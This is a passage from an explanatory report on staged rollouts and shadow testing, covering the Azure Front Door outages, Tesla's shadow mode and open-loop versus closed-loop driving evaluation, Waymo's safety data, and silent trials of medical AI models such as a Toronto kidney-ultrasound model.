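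Servers reported success before they crashed, so ConfigShield found every stage healthy and sent the faulty data around the world. Tiwari and colleagues don't say how long the delay was. *Technical Autopsy of the Azure Front Door Configuration Failure* puts it at about six minutes, but this is weak evidence because it is an unsourced blog post that gets the year of the outage wrong. Still, a complete rollout took only 5 to 10 minutes, so a delay of a few minutes would have been enough for the faulty data to pass every stage.

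Gandalf caught the network agent's fault, which took at least 24 hours to appear, because the update was still in Canary and Gandalf was still monitoring it. ConfigShield missed a fault that appeared far sooner, because that rollout moved even faster. To judge whether a bake time is safe, a company therefore has to compare it with how long the errors take to appear.

The outage affected every application that used Front Door. InfoQ's *Azure Front Door Outage* lists Microsoft 365, Xbox Live and the Azure Portal, the website where customers manage their Azure services, among those affected. SiliconANGLE's *Azure outage takes multiple Microsoft services, customer websites offline* (2025) adds Starbucks, Costco and Capital One. ThousandEyes' *Microsoft Azure Front Door Outage Analysis* (2025) reports that servers, observed from outside Microsoft, refused connections immediately instead of slowing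 down gradually, which suggested faulty settings rather than a lack of capacity.

The table gives the main times in UTC. The 9 October times come from *Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2025), a copy of Microsoft's timeline. The 29 October times come from InfoQ and from Pingoru's *Rise Up incident*, which reproduces part of Microsoft's review.

| Event | 9 October | 29 October |
|---|---|---|
| Customers first affected | 07:50 | 15:41 |
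| Monitoring detects the problem | 08:13 | 15:48 |
| Main recovery begins | 09:08, automatic restarts | 17:40, return to earlier settings |
| Microsoft considers the outage over | 16:00 | 00:05 the next day |

Detection took seven minutes on 29 October, compared with 23 minutes on 9 October, but the faster detection helped little because the faulty data was already everywhere. InfoQ quotes an early explanation that a software defect let the change bypass safety validation. According to the fuller account from December, however, the checks ran and passed, so making sure that they ran would not have prevented the outage.

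### The faulty recovery copy

After each successful rollout, Front Door saved the new settings as its "last known good" copy, which it used for automatic rollback. The label meant only that the settings had passed ConfigShield's checks. On 29 October the faulty settings passed those checks, so they replaced the earlier copy. An automatic rollback to the latest copy would have restored the settings that had caused the crashes.

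According to InfoQ's timeline, engineers deployed a "last known good" configuration at 17:40, but Tiwari and colleagues don't explain how the engineers obtained a sound one. The *Technical Autopsy* blog post claims that the engineers removed the faulty customer settings from the saved copy by hand instead of returning to an older one. This is plausible, but the post cites no source for it.

Restarting the servers then took about 4.5 hours. Tiwari, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) explain in *Azure Front Door* that each server kept a local store of customers' settings in ready-to-use form, which would have let it recover in about an hour. A defect in the recovery process discarded this store, so the servers had to fetch and translate the settings of hundreds of thousands of customers again before they could work normally.

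Backups of an agent's memory can go bad in the same way. Suppose the shop backs up the refund agent's memory every night, and the agent writes its false note about coats on 1 March. When the accountants discover the problem on 21 March, the 20 most recent backups all contain the note. If the shop keeps backups for only two weeks, it has no clean copy left. If it still has the copy from 28 February, restoring that copy also deletes everything correct the agent has recorded since, so the shop may prefer to remove the false note by hand.

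Microsoft has since made it easier for engineers to return Front Door to any earlier saved version, not only the latest. It also moved some of its own critical services to a separate group of servers that run on day-old settings, so a fault has a day to appear elsewhere before it reaches them.

### Repairs, and a similar fault in 2026

Microsoft blocked customers' changes to Front Door from 29 October to 5 November while it added safeguards. It fixed the bugs and required cleanups to go through the same stages and checks as any other change. It also added stages and lengthened the bake time between them, so a customer's change took about 45 minutes to go worldwide instead of 5 to 10.

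Besides watching for longer, Microsoft made the fault appear sooner. Servers now finish all the work on new settings, including the steps that used to run in the background, before they report success. Tiwari and colleagues say that this reveals any problem from incompatible data within 10 seconds at each stage. Each server also runs a separate process, which Microsoft calls the Food Taster, that loads new settings first and handles no customer traffic. If it crashes, the master process never loads those settings. If the master process still crashes, the workers can now continue with the old settings.

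By March 2026 Microsoft had finished this work and cut the time for a worldwide change to about 20 minutes, and it planned to reach 15 by the end of April. In a drill that January, engineers gave the Food Taster faulty settings. It crashed as intended, and the update stopped within about five seconds without affecting customers. Tiwari and colleagues report that recovery work was unfinished in March. Microsoft planned to cut recovery from the worst failures to under 10 minutes in April and to isolate customers from one another's faults in June.

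The drill is good evidence that the Food Taster catches settings that crash it on loading. It is weaker evidence that the Food Taster catches faults that depend on visitors' requests, since it never receives any. Tiwari and colleagues acknowledge that some bugs stay hidden until a particular combination of traffic and settings occurs. Microsoft advises customers with critical applications to plan for Front Door being temporarily unavailable.

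The refund shop may do better to detect errors sooner than to run a longer canary. If it checked each refund against the warehouse's records every evening instead of waiting for the accountants, it could catch many refunds for coats that had not arrived, although it would have to allow for parcels still in the post. It could then run a shorter canary for that type of error.

Checks that finish too early have since caused problems elsewhere in Azure. On 30 September 2026, Microsoft was updating gateways that connect companies' own networks to its cloud. Customers have redundant gateway instances so that one can work while the other restarts. According to Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026), the update process treated restarted instances as healthy before they had recovered their settings and routes, so it moved on to the second instance while the first was still not ready. Some customers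 lost their connection as a result.

This time the saved copies were sound. After failing to fetch their settings for about 30 minutes, the gateways switched to their "last known good" copies and reconnected. Microsoft expects to have stronger health checks for them by March 2027.

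## Tesla's shadow mode and the testing of self-driving cars

Developers of self-driving software try to find its mistakes before it controls a car, because they can't undo a crash the way Microsoft's engineers could restore websites after the Front Door outages. Tesla, the American electric car maker, can do this cheaply because its customers' cars already have cameras and a powerful computer. New software can run on that computer while the customer drives, which Tesla calls shadow mode.

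Tesla has used "shadow mode" to mean two rather different things. In 2016 it promised to show statistically that its software would have driven more safely than people. By 2019 it was describing a narrower practice, in which it checks particular predictions and collects training data from the mistakes. Tesla can detect a wrong prediction about the next three seconds once those seconds have passed, but it is much harder to find out whether the software would have driven more safely, because that depends on drives that never took place.

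### The promise of 2016

In October 2016 Tesla announced that all its new cars would have the hardware to drive themselves, although the software was not ready. *Tesla to build self-driving tech into all cars* (Chapman, 2016) reported that the software would meanwhile run in shadow mode and gather data on when it might have avoided or caused accidents. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, hoped to show regulators a statistically significant amount of this data, and Tesla would let the software control the cars only after that.

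In shadow mode, the car would record each moment when the software would have acted. According to *Tesla’s new Autopilot will run in ‘shadow mode’* (2016), Tesla could then check whether the software would have avoided an accident the car had, and look for accidents the software would have caused. Musk expected the data to show "a material improvement in the accident rate" compared with manual driving. Teslarati's *Tesla pits human vs. computer while cars operate in ‘Shadow Mode’* also describes a log of the actions the software would have taken, which Tesla would compare with the driver's.

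This comparison makes it easier to tell when the software would have prevented a crash than when it would have caused one. Suppose a driver looks at his phone and hits a parked van, and according to the log the software would have braked two seconds earlier. That is good evidence for the software, since earlier braking would almost certainly have helped. Now suppose the software fails to detect a parked van, but the driver brakes in time. With no crash to investigate, Tesla has only a logged disagreement about braking, and has to work out whether the software would have braked a moment later or not at all.

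The data therefore includes the crashes that human drivers had, but not the ones the software would have had. Unless Tesla investigates disagreements between the software and the driver as carefully as it investigates crashes, the count will make the software look safer than it is.

Tesla's regular safety reports instead compare crashes with Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, switched on and crashes with it off. This comparison provides little evidence about the 2016 promise, because with Autopilot on the software is steering under a driver's supervision, and people use it more on motorways, where there are fewer crashes per mile anyway.

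### What Tesla told the California regulator

Tesla itself defined shadow mode in a letter to the California Department of Motor Vehicles about its testing in the year to the end of November 2017. It wrote that in this mode "features run in the background without actuating vehicle controls", according to Automotive Testing Technology International, which quoted the letter in February 2018. Tesla could compare these features with the existing Autopilot and with the way people drive. It wrote that hundreds of thousands of customers' cars were taking part, and that it could draw on billions of miles of driving.

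California requires companies that test self-driving cars on its public roads to report disengagements, which occur when control passes from the software back to a person. Tesla had none to report because it had not tested any cars in autonomous mode on those roads that year. California law treated a customer's car in shadow mode as an ordinary car. That seems reasonable for safety, since the software doesn't control the car. People drove the billions of miles cited in the letter, so Tesla was learning how the software would respond to situations that human drivers had created.

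### Predicting that a car will cut in

Tesla described its narrower practice to investors at its Autonomy Day in April 2019. CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autonomy Day* (2019) reports the explanation given by Andrej Karpathy, who then led Tesla's work on neural networks (programs that learn from examples), of the search for inaccuracies that could help train the system.

One of Karpathy's examples was a network that predicts whether a car in the next lane is about to cut in. In shadow mode, the computer records the network's prediction, but the car doesn't slow down. A few seconds later, the cameras show whether the other car moved over. Tesla can then check the prediction automatically, and nobody has to judge whether the human drove well.

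If the network predicts 10,000 cut-ins in a week and 9,000 of them happen, the other 1,000 are false alarms, each of which might have made the car brake for no reason. If another 600 cars cut in without a prediction, the network has missed 600 of the 9,600 real cut-ins, or about 6%. Tesla has both figures by the end of the week, whereas the refund shop from the earlier sections would have waited almost three weeks to learn about its first wrong payment.

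Tesla's patent *Generating ground truth for machine learning from time series elements* applies the same idea more widely. Its method derives the correct answer for one moment from a series of recordings made around that moment. For example, a camera may not show which way a lane bends beyond the top of a hill, but the recording from a few seconds later does.

The check works because the prediction doesn't affect the other driver. Once the software is in control, it may brake when it predicts a cut-in, which opens a gap and encourages the other driver to move over. The prediction then comes true partly because the software made it, so the accuracy measured in shadow mode may not hold exactly when the software is driving.

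### From a wrong prediction to a new version

Sending every recording from every car would be far too expensive, so Tesla needs a way to choose which ones to send. *System and Method for Obtaining Training Data* (Karpathy, 2025), a European patent that Tesla filed in 2019, describes a small program called a trigger classifier. Suppose the main network has trouble recognising tunnel exits. Engineers collect perhaps only a hundred or a thousand pictures, some with tunnel exits and some without, and train the trigger classifier on them. They then send it over the air to customers' cars, where it needs little extra computing power because it works on data that the main network has already partly processed.

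The trigger scores what the cameras see. If the score is above a threshold, the car keeps and uploads the recording, along with details such as the speed, steering angle and time of day. Engineers can add conditions, such as collecting at most one recording every 30 minutes, or only when the driver has recently switched off a self-driving feature. People then review and label the recordings. Engineers train a new network on them and send it to the cars, where it too can run silently.

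Engineers can replace a trigger without changing the software that drives the car. According to the patent, a trigger for cobblestone roads could begin collecting pictures within minutes of being sent out. A patent doesn't prove that a company does what it describes, but Karpathy's public talks are consistent with this one. Dynamically Typed, a newsletter that covered his talk in 2021, reports that the dataset for a new version of Autopilot went through the shadow-mode loop seven times and ended up with a million ten-second videos. That is about 2,800 hours of driving, a tiny share of the billions of miles the fleet drives.

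In the same year, Karpathy disclosed that Tesla had 221 triggers. Su, who writes about the car industry for the Chinese site 42HOW, points out that many of them had nothing to do with the driver. One went off when the radar detected an object that the camera did not, and another when the outline the software draws around an object jumped about too much. Su thinks other carmakers misunderstood shadow mode as only a comparison between the software's decisions and the driver's.

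Outsiders have mostly described the same mechanism. A Tesla owner who examines the cars' software and posts as greentheonly has reported finding triggers that request short recordings. He has disputed that the cars ran a complete self-driving system in the background whose choices Tesla compared with the human driver's. His inspections are informal and cover only certain software versions, so Tesla may have done more than he found.

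Triggers can easily miss a silent error. If the radar and the camera both fail to detect a dark object on the road, a trigger that looks for mismatches between them doesn't fire. Su also describes how a car's software often detects an object in some frames and loses it in others, and a later step smooths over the missing frames. The final decision then matches the human's, so comparing the decisions doesn't reveal the failed detections.

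### When the software and the driver disagree

The software can disagree with the human driver without being wrong. One common measure of disagreement, average displacement error, is the average distance between where the software planned to be and where the human went. Suppose a human overtakes a cyclist and the software would have waited behind her. Three seconds later the two positions might be 15 metres apart, although both choices were safe. But on a narrow street, a plan that differs from the human's by only 40 centimetres could drive the car's mirror into the cyclist's shoulder. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of software that turns camera images directly into a driving plan, lists the penalty for valid alternatives among the reasons such tests mislead.

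Human drivers also make mistakes, and no two drive alike. Su quotes an engineer who proposes that if the driver's actions differ greatly from the software's, the driver has probably made a mistake and needs a warning, and if the difference is small, the software should learn from the driver. This seems like a poor rule in general, because the difference would also be very large if the driver braked hard for a child the software had failed to detect.

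When the software is clearly wrong, engineers still have to find out why. If it would have braked for no apparent reason, it may have detected an obstacle that wasn't there, or it may have correctly detected a pedestrian and wrongly predicted that he would step into the road. Su reports that companies often trace these cases by hand, which is expensive, and that much of the data they upload is useless.

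The refund shop has a similar problem when its clerk and its silent agent disagree, but its accountants eventually settle many of the cases. With driving, nobody later finds out how an overtaking manoeuvre would have gone if the car never made it.

### The human keeps correcting the situation

Shadow mode is an open-loop test, so the system's decisions do not affect the input it receives next. Suppose a slight fault makes the software drift to the right by ten centimetres a second. In shadow mode the human keeps the car in the middle of the lane, so every second the software starts again from the middle and the log shows another disagreement of ten centimetres. If the software were steering, the car would be a metre off centre after ten seconds, perhaps on the kerb.

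The software also has few examples of driving a metre off, because it learned from recordings of people who were nearly always in the middle of their lane. It may therefore drive worse near the kerb than in the middle, which would make a second mistake more likely after the first.

Ross and Bagnell (2010) worked out how bad this can get in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, a paper about programs that learn by copying an expert. Suppose a task has T steps, and in the situations that the expert encounters, the program makes a mistake with average probability ε per step. As long as the program has made no mistakes, it is in the same situations as the expert. The chance that it makes its first mistake somewhere in the T steps is therefore at most Tε. After that mistake it may be in situations it has never met, and in the worst case it gets every remaining step wrong, which is at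 most T steps. The expected number of wrong steps is therefore at most

Tε × T = T²ε.

In shadow mode the expected number of mistakes is only Tε, because the human undoes each one before the next step. Doubling the task's length doubles the mistakes in the shadow log but quadruples the upper limit on mistakes on the road.

Take a program with a 1% chance of error at each step, and suppose that its first mistake spoils every later step. Step t is right only if all the steps up to and including t were right, which has probability 0.99^t. The expected number of wrong steps in 100 is therefore

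100 − (0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99¹⁰⁰) ≈ 37.

An engineer who reads the shadow log for the same 100 steps would expect to find one disagreement.

| Steps | Expected mistakes in shadow mode | Expected wrong steps if the first mistake spoils the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 10.9 |
| 100 | 1 | 37.2 |
| 200 | 2 | 114.3 |

This is the worst case, and mistakes in real driving usually have smaller effects. If the software detects that it has drifted and returns to the middle within five steps, each mistake leads to about five wrong steps, and 100 steps contain about five wrong ones instead of 37. So how well the software recovers matters as much as how often it errs, and shadow mode provides hardly any evidence about recovery. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of methods for improving driving software after its first training, makes the same criticism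 of open-loop tests generally. It adds that they can't measure how the car and other road users respond to each other.

More shadow driving doesn't solve this, because the human stays in the middle of the lane however many miles the log covers. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) proposed letting the program drive and asking an expert what it should have done in the situations it reached. In a racing game, a program trained this way eventually stopped falling off the track, whereas extra recordings of the human's laps barely helped. On a real road, the program would make its mistakes among real people, so developers mostly use simulators.

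The same limit applies to AI agents, but more to some than to others. The refund agent usually makes one decision per request, so its errors have little chance to compound. The agent that negotiates with suppliers is more like a driver, because each decision affects the situations it faces later. If a human buyer sends all the actual emails while the agent runs silently, the test can't show how the agent would deal with a supplier it had offended on the first day.

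### Testing the open-loop scores

Codevilla, López, Koltun and Dosovitskiy (2018) used a simulator to compare the open-loop scores of 45 driving models with their closed-loop driving, in which each decision changes the situation the software faces next. They measured how closely each model's steering matched recorded driving, then let the model drive. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) lists their measures of closed-loop driving: how many trips the model completed, how far it got towards the goal, and how far it drove between infractions. Even the best open-loop measures predicted these only loosely, and two models with the same steering error could drive very differently.

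Dauner, Hallgarten, Geiger and Chitta (2023) found an even sharper contrast when they scored planners from 0 to 100 on recorded city traffic. A fairly simple planner, which followed the lane, kept its distance and chose among a few simulated options, scored about 92 in closed-loop driving but only 42 in the open-loop test. They also built a small network that received only the centre line of the lane and the car's own recent movement, with no information about other cars. It scored 86 in the open-loop test, better than much more elaborate systems, but only about 50 in closed-loop driving.

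A car's recent movement is a very good predictor of where a human will drive it in the next few seconds, which is why such a network could do so well even though it would drive terribly in traffic.

Newer open-loop tests are better. NAVSIM, for example, checks whether the software's planned path for the next four seconds would make the car hit anything, leave the road or fail to make progress, rather than only measuring the distance from the human's path. The other cars follow their recorded paths whatever the software does. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compares published NAVSIM scores with scores from Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test in a simulator. Of the 15 methods in the study, eight had complete results for both tests.

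The rank correlation between the overall scores was 0.90, where 1 would mean that both tests ranked the methods identically and 0 that the rankings were unrelated. This is much better than the older results suggest, but some methods still changed places. Very cautious ones did well in NAVSIM but lost points in Bench2Drive for driving slowly or running out of time. The progress measure had a correlation of 0.83 with closed-loop performance, and the collision measure only 0.45. With eight methods, a correlation of 0.45 could easily be chance, so it isn't clear that the collision measure predicts closed-loop performance.

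*iPad* (2025) compares scores across 20 saved versions of the driving system it introduces, taken from different points in training. Versions with better open-loop scores for progress also drove better in the closed loop, but versions with better open-loop collision scores tended to drive worse. The suggested explanation is that real drivers react to the car, while the recorded drivers in the open-loop test do not. A plan to merge into a gap may look like a collision in a recording, even though the driver behind would have slowed down. The result may not apply to other systems, but it is a reason to doubt that shadow data can show that software avoids crashes.

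*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* treats scores like NAVSIM's as indirect evidence and recommends at least one closed-loop test with traffic that reacts to the car. That seems right. A good open-loop score is a sensible requirement for moving on to further testing, but it shouldn't replace that testing.

### Simulating what would have happened

Developers can recover some of the missing consequences by simulating them. When a trained operator takes over from the software in one of Waymo's test cars, the company can't observe whether there would have been a crash without the takeover. Waymo, a driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent, therefore continues the drive in a simulator with the software still in control, using models of how the other road users would have responded.

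*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall et al., 2020) covers 6.1 million miles driven with operators in 2019 and 65,000 driverless miles up to September 2020. The cars had 18 actual collisions or minor contacts, and simulations produced another 29. Counting only the actual events would have missed more than 60% of the total.

Another Waymo study comes close to what Musk promised in 2016. Scanlon and colleagues (2021) reconstructed 72 fatal crashes that happened in and around Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017, and replaced a human driver with Waymo's software in the reconstructions. When the software replaced the driver who had started the crash, it avoided all of the crashes. When it replaced the other driver, it avoided 82% and made a further 10% less severe. In the remaining cases, another car hit it from behind.

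These results are impressive, though they come from Waymo's own researchers. They also have the bias described above, because the sample contains only crashes that humans had. Software should do very well on this sample because it avoids crashes caused by drinking or speeding, but the sample can't reveal a new kind of crash that only software would have.

A simulation's accuracy also depends on how it models other people. If the simulated drivers brake too promptly, the simulation misses some crashes, and if they never react, it produces crashes that a real driver would have prevented. Simulating the next five seconds is probably much more reliable than simulating the next five minutes, so the method suits sudden collisions better than slow mistakes such as taking a road that later turns out to be flooded.

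In late 2025 Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's self-driving software, gave a talk summarised by Merritt, a commentator who follows the company. Elluswamy called evaluation the hardest problem, since models may perform well offline and then fail on the road. Tesla has also trained a neural network to generate the video that a simulated car's eight cameras would record as it moves, so each decision by the driving software affects the video it receives next. Engineers can use the simulation to test a new version of the software on an old failure, or to add a pedestrian who wasn't in the original scene.

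### Letting the software steer

However good the simulator, developers eventually have to let the software control a car, and then its actions take effect at once. Developers can't hold back a turn of the wheel overnight, as the shop holds back a refund, so they can only limit how much harm a bad turn is likely to do and how many cars could make it.

In June 2022, California permitted Cruise, General Motors' driverless-taxi company, to charge for driverless rides in up to 30 cars, but only in parts of San Francisco, between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., at no more than 30 miles an hour, and not in heavy rain or fog. Waymo introduced higher speeds as a separate stage. It opened its driverless service in the Phoenix area to the public in October 2020, began driverless motorway trips for its employees there in January 2024, and offered them to the public only in November 2025.

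These limits make a canary safer but less representative. A car that drives only at night and at 30 miles an hour will meet few schoolchildren and no motorway traffic. Many situations are also so rare that the car won't meet them for years, even within the permitted area.

On 11 December 2023, a Waymo car in Phoenix came up behind a pickup truck that was being towed backwards, at an angle across two lanes. Waymo's software wrongly predicted the pickup's path, apparently because the pickup wasn't pointing in the direction it was moving, and the car hit it. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup.

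Nobody was hurt in the collisions. Waymo began sending out corrected software nine days later, on 20 December, and finished updating the fleet on 12 January 2024. In February it filed a recall of the earlier software, which covered 444 cars.

By then, Waymo's service had been open to the public for more than three years, and its driverless cars had covered over seven million miles. The faulty part may not have been on the road for all of that time. The second collision shows why the number of cars matters. Two cars with the same software are likely to make the same unusual mistake within minutes of each other, which two human drivers probably would not do.

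Shadow mode might have caught this fault. The software made a wrong prediction about another vehicle, and the error would have been visible within a few seconds without a collision, as it is when a car cuts in. But a car running the software in shadow mode would first have had to encounter a pickup being towed backwards and at an angle, and a trigger would have had to select the recording.

*Driving to Safety*, a RAND report (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), calculates how much driving it takes to learn about rare harms. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the same 3/p rule that applies to the shop's refunds, a self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was no worse than human drivers. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour. To show reliably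 that the cars were 20% better than human drivers, the same fleet would need about 11 billion miles, or 500 years. Cruise's 30 cars, averaging 20 miles an hour for eight hours a night, would have needed over 150 years to drive 275 million miles.

Musk gave a figure of the same order. ClimateWire reported in October 2016 that he expected statistically significant evidence about deaths after 6 billion autonomous miles, based on one death per 60 million miles worldwide. Human drivers would have about 100 fatal crashes in that distance, give or take ten by chance, so a 20% improvement would be barely detectable. Tesla's cars were then covering 1 to 1.5 million miles a day on Autopilot, and at that rate they would have needed 11 to 16 years to reach 6 billion. Tesla can't use its billions of shadow miles instead, because any deaths in those miles would result from human driving.

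Less severe harms are more common, so testing for them takes less driving. Kalra and Paddock put the average rate of reported injuries for human drivers in 2013 at 77 per 100 million miles. A fleet could show that it was no worse by driving 3.9 million miles without a reported injury. According to Sina Finance's *Tesla Q2 earnings call transcript* (2026), Tesla said in July 2026 that its driverless taxis had covered more than 380,000 unsupervised miles in six cities without a major accident. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because at the 2013 rate human drivers would have about a 75% chance of covering the same distance without a reported injury. City driving is probably riskier than average, which would make that chance lower.

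Waymo has much more evidence. It reported 127 million driverless miles up to September 2025, which is plenty for comparing injuries but less than half the miles required by Kalra and Paddock's simplest test for deaths. Waymo also changed its software many times during that period, so no single version drove all those miles.

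## Medical AI run silently beside doctors

Hospitals also test AI models in shadow mode. The model runs on current patients, the doctors treating them can't see its predictions, and researchers later compare the predictions with what happened. *Artificial intelligence in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) lists "silent trial", "silent evaluation" and "shadow trial" as names for this practice. It may take months to find out whether a model was right that a baby would need kidney surgery, whereas Tesla's cameras reveal within seconds when its software has wrongly predicted that a car will cut in.

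### A model for swollen kidneys

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) tested a model at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto. The model examines ultrasound images of infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney that develops when urine drains poorly. Some of these kidneys recover on their own and others need surgery. Doctors usually find out which by repeating the ultrasound every three to six months for several years, and some children also have tests that involve radiation and a catheter. The researchers hoped the model could predict from a single ultrasound whether a child would need surgery.

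The researchers developed the model on 1,643 kidney scans from 294 children. The silent trial then ran from August to December 2020. Doctors treated their patients as usual, while a separate research team ran the model on the images from each visit and recorded its predictions. The team later looked up which children the surgeons had decided to operate on.

The table shows results for the version of the model that used only images. AUROC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen kidney that needed surgery than to a randomly chosen one that didn't, so guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5.

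| Test | AUROC | Kidneys needing surgery that it flagged | Other kidneys that it correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scans held back during development | 0.90 | 92% | 69% |
| First silent trial | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| First silent trial, image format corrected | 0.84 | 99% | 26% |
| Second silent trial, after retraining | 0.92 | 99% | 52% |

In the first silent trial the model flagged all 523 scans, which made it useless. The researchers suspected that three differences from the development data had caused this: the children were younger (35 weeks old on average, compared with 61), more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right side, and the images looked different. Giving the model each child's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUROC only to 0.51.

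The image format was the main problem. The development images were JPEGs, but the new ones were PNGs. Putting the new images through the same cropping and other preparation did not help. When the researchers also saved them as JPEGs and reloaded them, the AUROC rose to 0.84, or 0.85 with age and side included. The paper's abstract attributes the recovery to correcting all three differences, but these figures suggest that age and side made little difference.

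The researchers didn't need to wait for any operations to discover this fault, because a model that flags every kidney is visibly broken after a day or two in the clinic. If the model had cleared every kidney, the fault would have been harder to notice, because most of these kidneys recover and each prediction would have looked plausible. The researchers did need surgical outcomes to measure subtler errors, such as how many healthy kidneys the repaired model still flagged.

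The second silent trial had 711 scans, and 75 showed kidneys that needed surgery. The retrained model flagged about 74 of those and about 305 of the other 636, so only about one flagged scan in five showed a kidney that needed surgery. Because the model missed only about one of the 75, it is more useful for reassuring parents whose child's scan isn't flagged than for booking surgery.

Kwong and colleagues also checked whether the model worked equally well for different groups. It caught every obstructed kidney among girls, but there were only six such scans. Using the formula from the refund canary, a model that misses 39% of such scans would still have a 5% chance of catching all six.

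The outcome is also imperfect because it records what surgeons decided. Surgeons can disagree, and some parents prefer to wait. The paper doesn't report how long the researchers followed each child, so some kidneys they counted as harmless may have needed an operation later.

### How common silent trials are

Campanella, Croken and colleagues (2026), in *STEP*, cite a recent review that found 75 silent evaluations of medical AI in 16 countries. To their knowledge, theirs is the only one of the 75 that tested a model that reads ordinary stained tissue slides. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) describes what appears to be the same review, led by the university's researchers. They found that hospitals run these trials in very different ways and have no formal guidelines to follow. Some trials used accuracy measures that were no use to clinicians,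 and others gave no details of how the model performed in a clinic.

Campanella and colleagues recommend that a silent trial measure accuracy and also check whether the system finds all the eligible patients, how often it fails to produce a result, and whether the result arrives in time for a doctor to use it. A model may also depend on information that staff entered only after the doctor had to decide. Researchers can easily miss this if they test only on old records, which already contain that information.

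In published trials and plans, the silent phase often lasts around half a year. Great Ormond Street Hospital in London ran a model silently from January to June 2024 to predict how long children with heart conditions would stay. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports that the run covered 1,052 admissions. *A questionnaire-based model to prioritize additional support during HIV testing encounters* suggests a silent phase of 6 to 12 months, followed by about a year of comparing clinics that use the model with clinics that don't.

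### Waiting for the outcome

A six-month silent trial is long enough to test a model that predicts a child's hospital stay, because the outcome is known when the child goes home. *Cardiology hospital admission risk prediction* describes a model at Amsterdam's university hospital that runs silently every morning. It estimates the risk that each of the day's heart outpatients will die or have an unplanned hospital admission within two years. Six months is much too short to test this model. If the hospital collected predictions for six months, the last outcomes would arrive two and a half years after the start.

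Scoring the predictions early would make the model look worse than it is. An admission in the first week confirms a warning immediately, but a warning can't be called false until the full two years have passed. Suppose the model flags 100 patients, and 40 of them die or are admitted at an even pace over the two years. Only ten would have done so after six months, so scoring the model then would count 90 false alarms instead of 60.

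To shorten the wait, researchers can measure an earlier outcome that is correlated with the one that matters, as *AI as an intervention* (2025) suggests. The Amsterdam researchers, for example, could count admissions within 30 days. But a model may be good at recognising patients who are about to collapse and bad at recognising those who will decline slowly, and the 30-day figures would show only how well it recognises the first group.

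If researchers can't shorten the wait for outcomes, they at least need to match each outcome to the right prediction when it arrives. STEP, the software that Campanella and colleagues built for silent trials in pathology, stores every prediction with the model's name and version, and lets a hospital attach later information to that prediction.

### What doctors would do with the output

A silent trial can't show how doctors would respond to a model's output, because they never see it. Kwong and colleagues asked 44 families for their views, and 68% supported the use of AI in their care, but this is little evidence of what a surgeon would do when the model disagreed with her. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* (2026) sets out six stages for testing AI that helps choose heart drugs. It puts the silent trial third and leaves automation bias,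 the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion too readily, to the fourth stage, when doctors start seeing the output.

From July to September 2024, a language model in 16 Kenyan clinics gave clinicians live advice based on their notes. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports that doctors later reviewed 1,469 records and found actively harmful recommendations in 115. In 67 of those cases (58%), the harmful recommendation appeared in the clinician's final notes. The advice also fully removed a risk from the clinician's original notes in 118 cases. In 62% of all cases, clinicians left their notes unchanged.

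A silent run could have revealed the 115 harmful recommendations, but not that more than half of them would end up in the notes or how often clinicians would ignore good advice. The review was retrospective and did not establish whether any patients were harmed.

Experience doesn't reliably protect doctors from being misled by incorrect AI suggestions. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of mammograms in which such suggestions roughly halved the accuracy of experienced radiologists.

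A silent trial also can't show how a patient would respond to a treatment that only the model recommended. *Large Language Model Recommendations for Empiric Antibiotics Versus Clinician Prescribing* (2026) compared a language model's choice of antibiotics with the doctors' choice in 493 past admissions. The model followed the prescribing guidelines more closely. But the patients had received the doctors' antibiotics, so where the choices differed, nobody knows how the patients would have done on the model's. The study warns against treating its results as evidence of safety or better care.

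### How a live model alters its own results

A model's accuracy is easier to measure in a silent trial because its predictions don't affect the recorded outcomes, called labels, that researchers score them against. Once the model is live, doctors act on its warnings, and if they prevent what it predicted, the prediction looks wrong.

The table uses a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, of whom 100 will deteriorate under normal care. A model flags 150 patients, including 80 of those 100. In the first row, the model runs silently. In the other two, doctors treat everyone it flags, and the treatment prevents half of the 80 deteriorations in one row and nine-tenths in the other.

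| | Patients who deteriorate | Share of them that the model flagged | Share of flagged patients who deteriorate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 100 | 80% | 53% |
| Live, half prevented | 60 | 67% | 27% |
| Live, nine-tenths prevented | 28 | 29% | 5% |

The model is identical in all three rows, but its measured accuracy falls as it helps more patients. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) reports the same effect in simulations and warns that a hospital might respond by changing or abandoning a model that works.

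The deterioration rate among unflagged patients is unaffected. It is 20 out of 850 in every row, so a hospital can still use it to check whether the model is missing more patients than before. This assumes that the model influences doctors only through its warnings.

Ansari and colleagues also derive a correction for the last column:

true share = observed share − (change in the overall rate caused by the model) / (share of patients flagged).

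In the second row, the model lowers the overall deterioration rate from 10% to 6% and flags 15% of patients. The true share is therefore 0.27 − (0.06 − 0.10)/0.15 ≈ 0.53, the same as in the silent trial.

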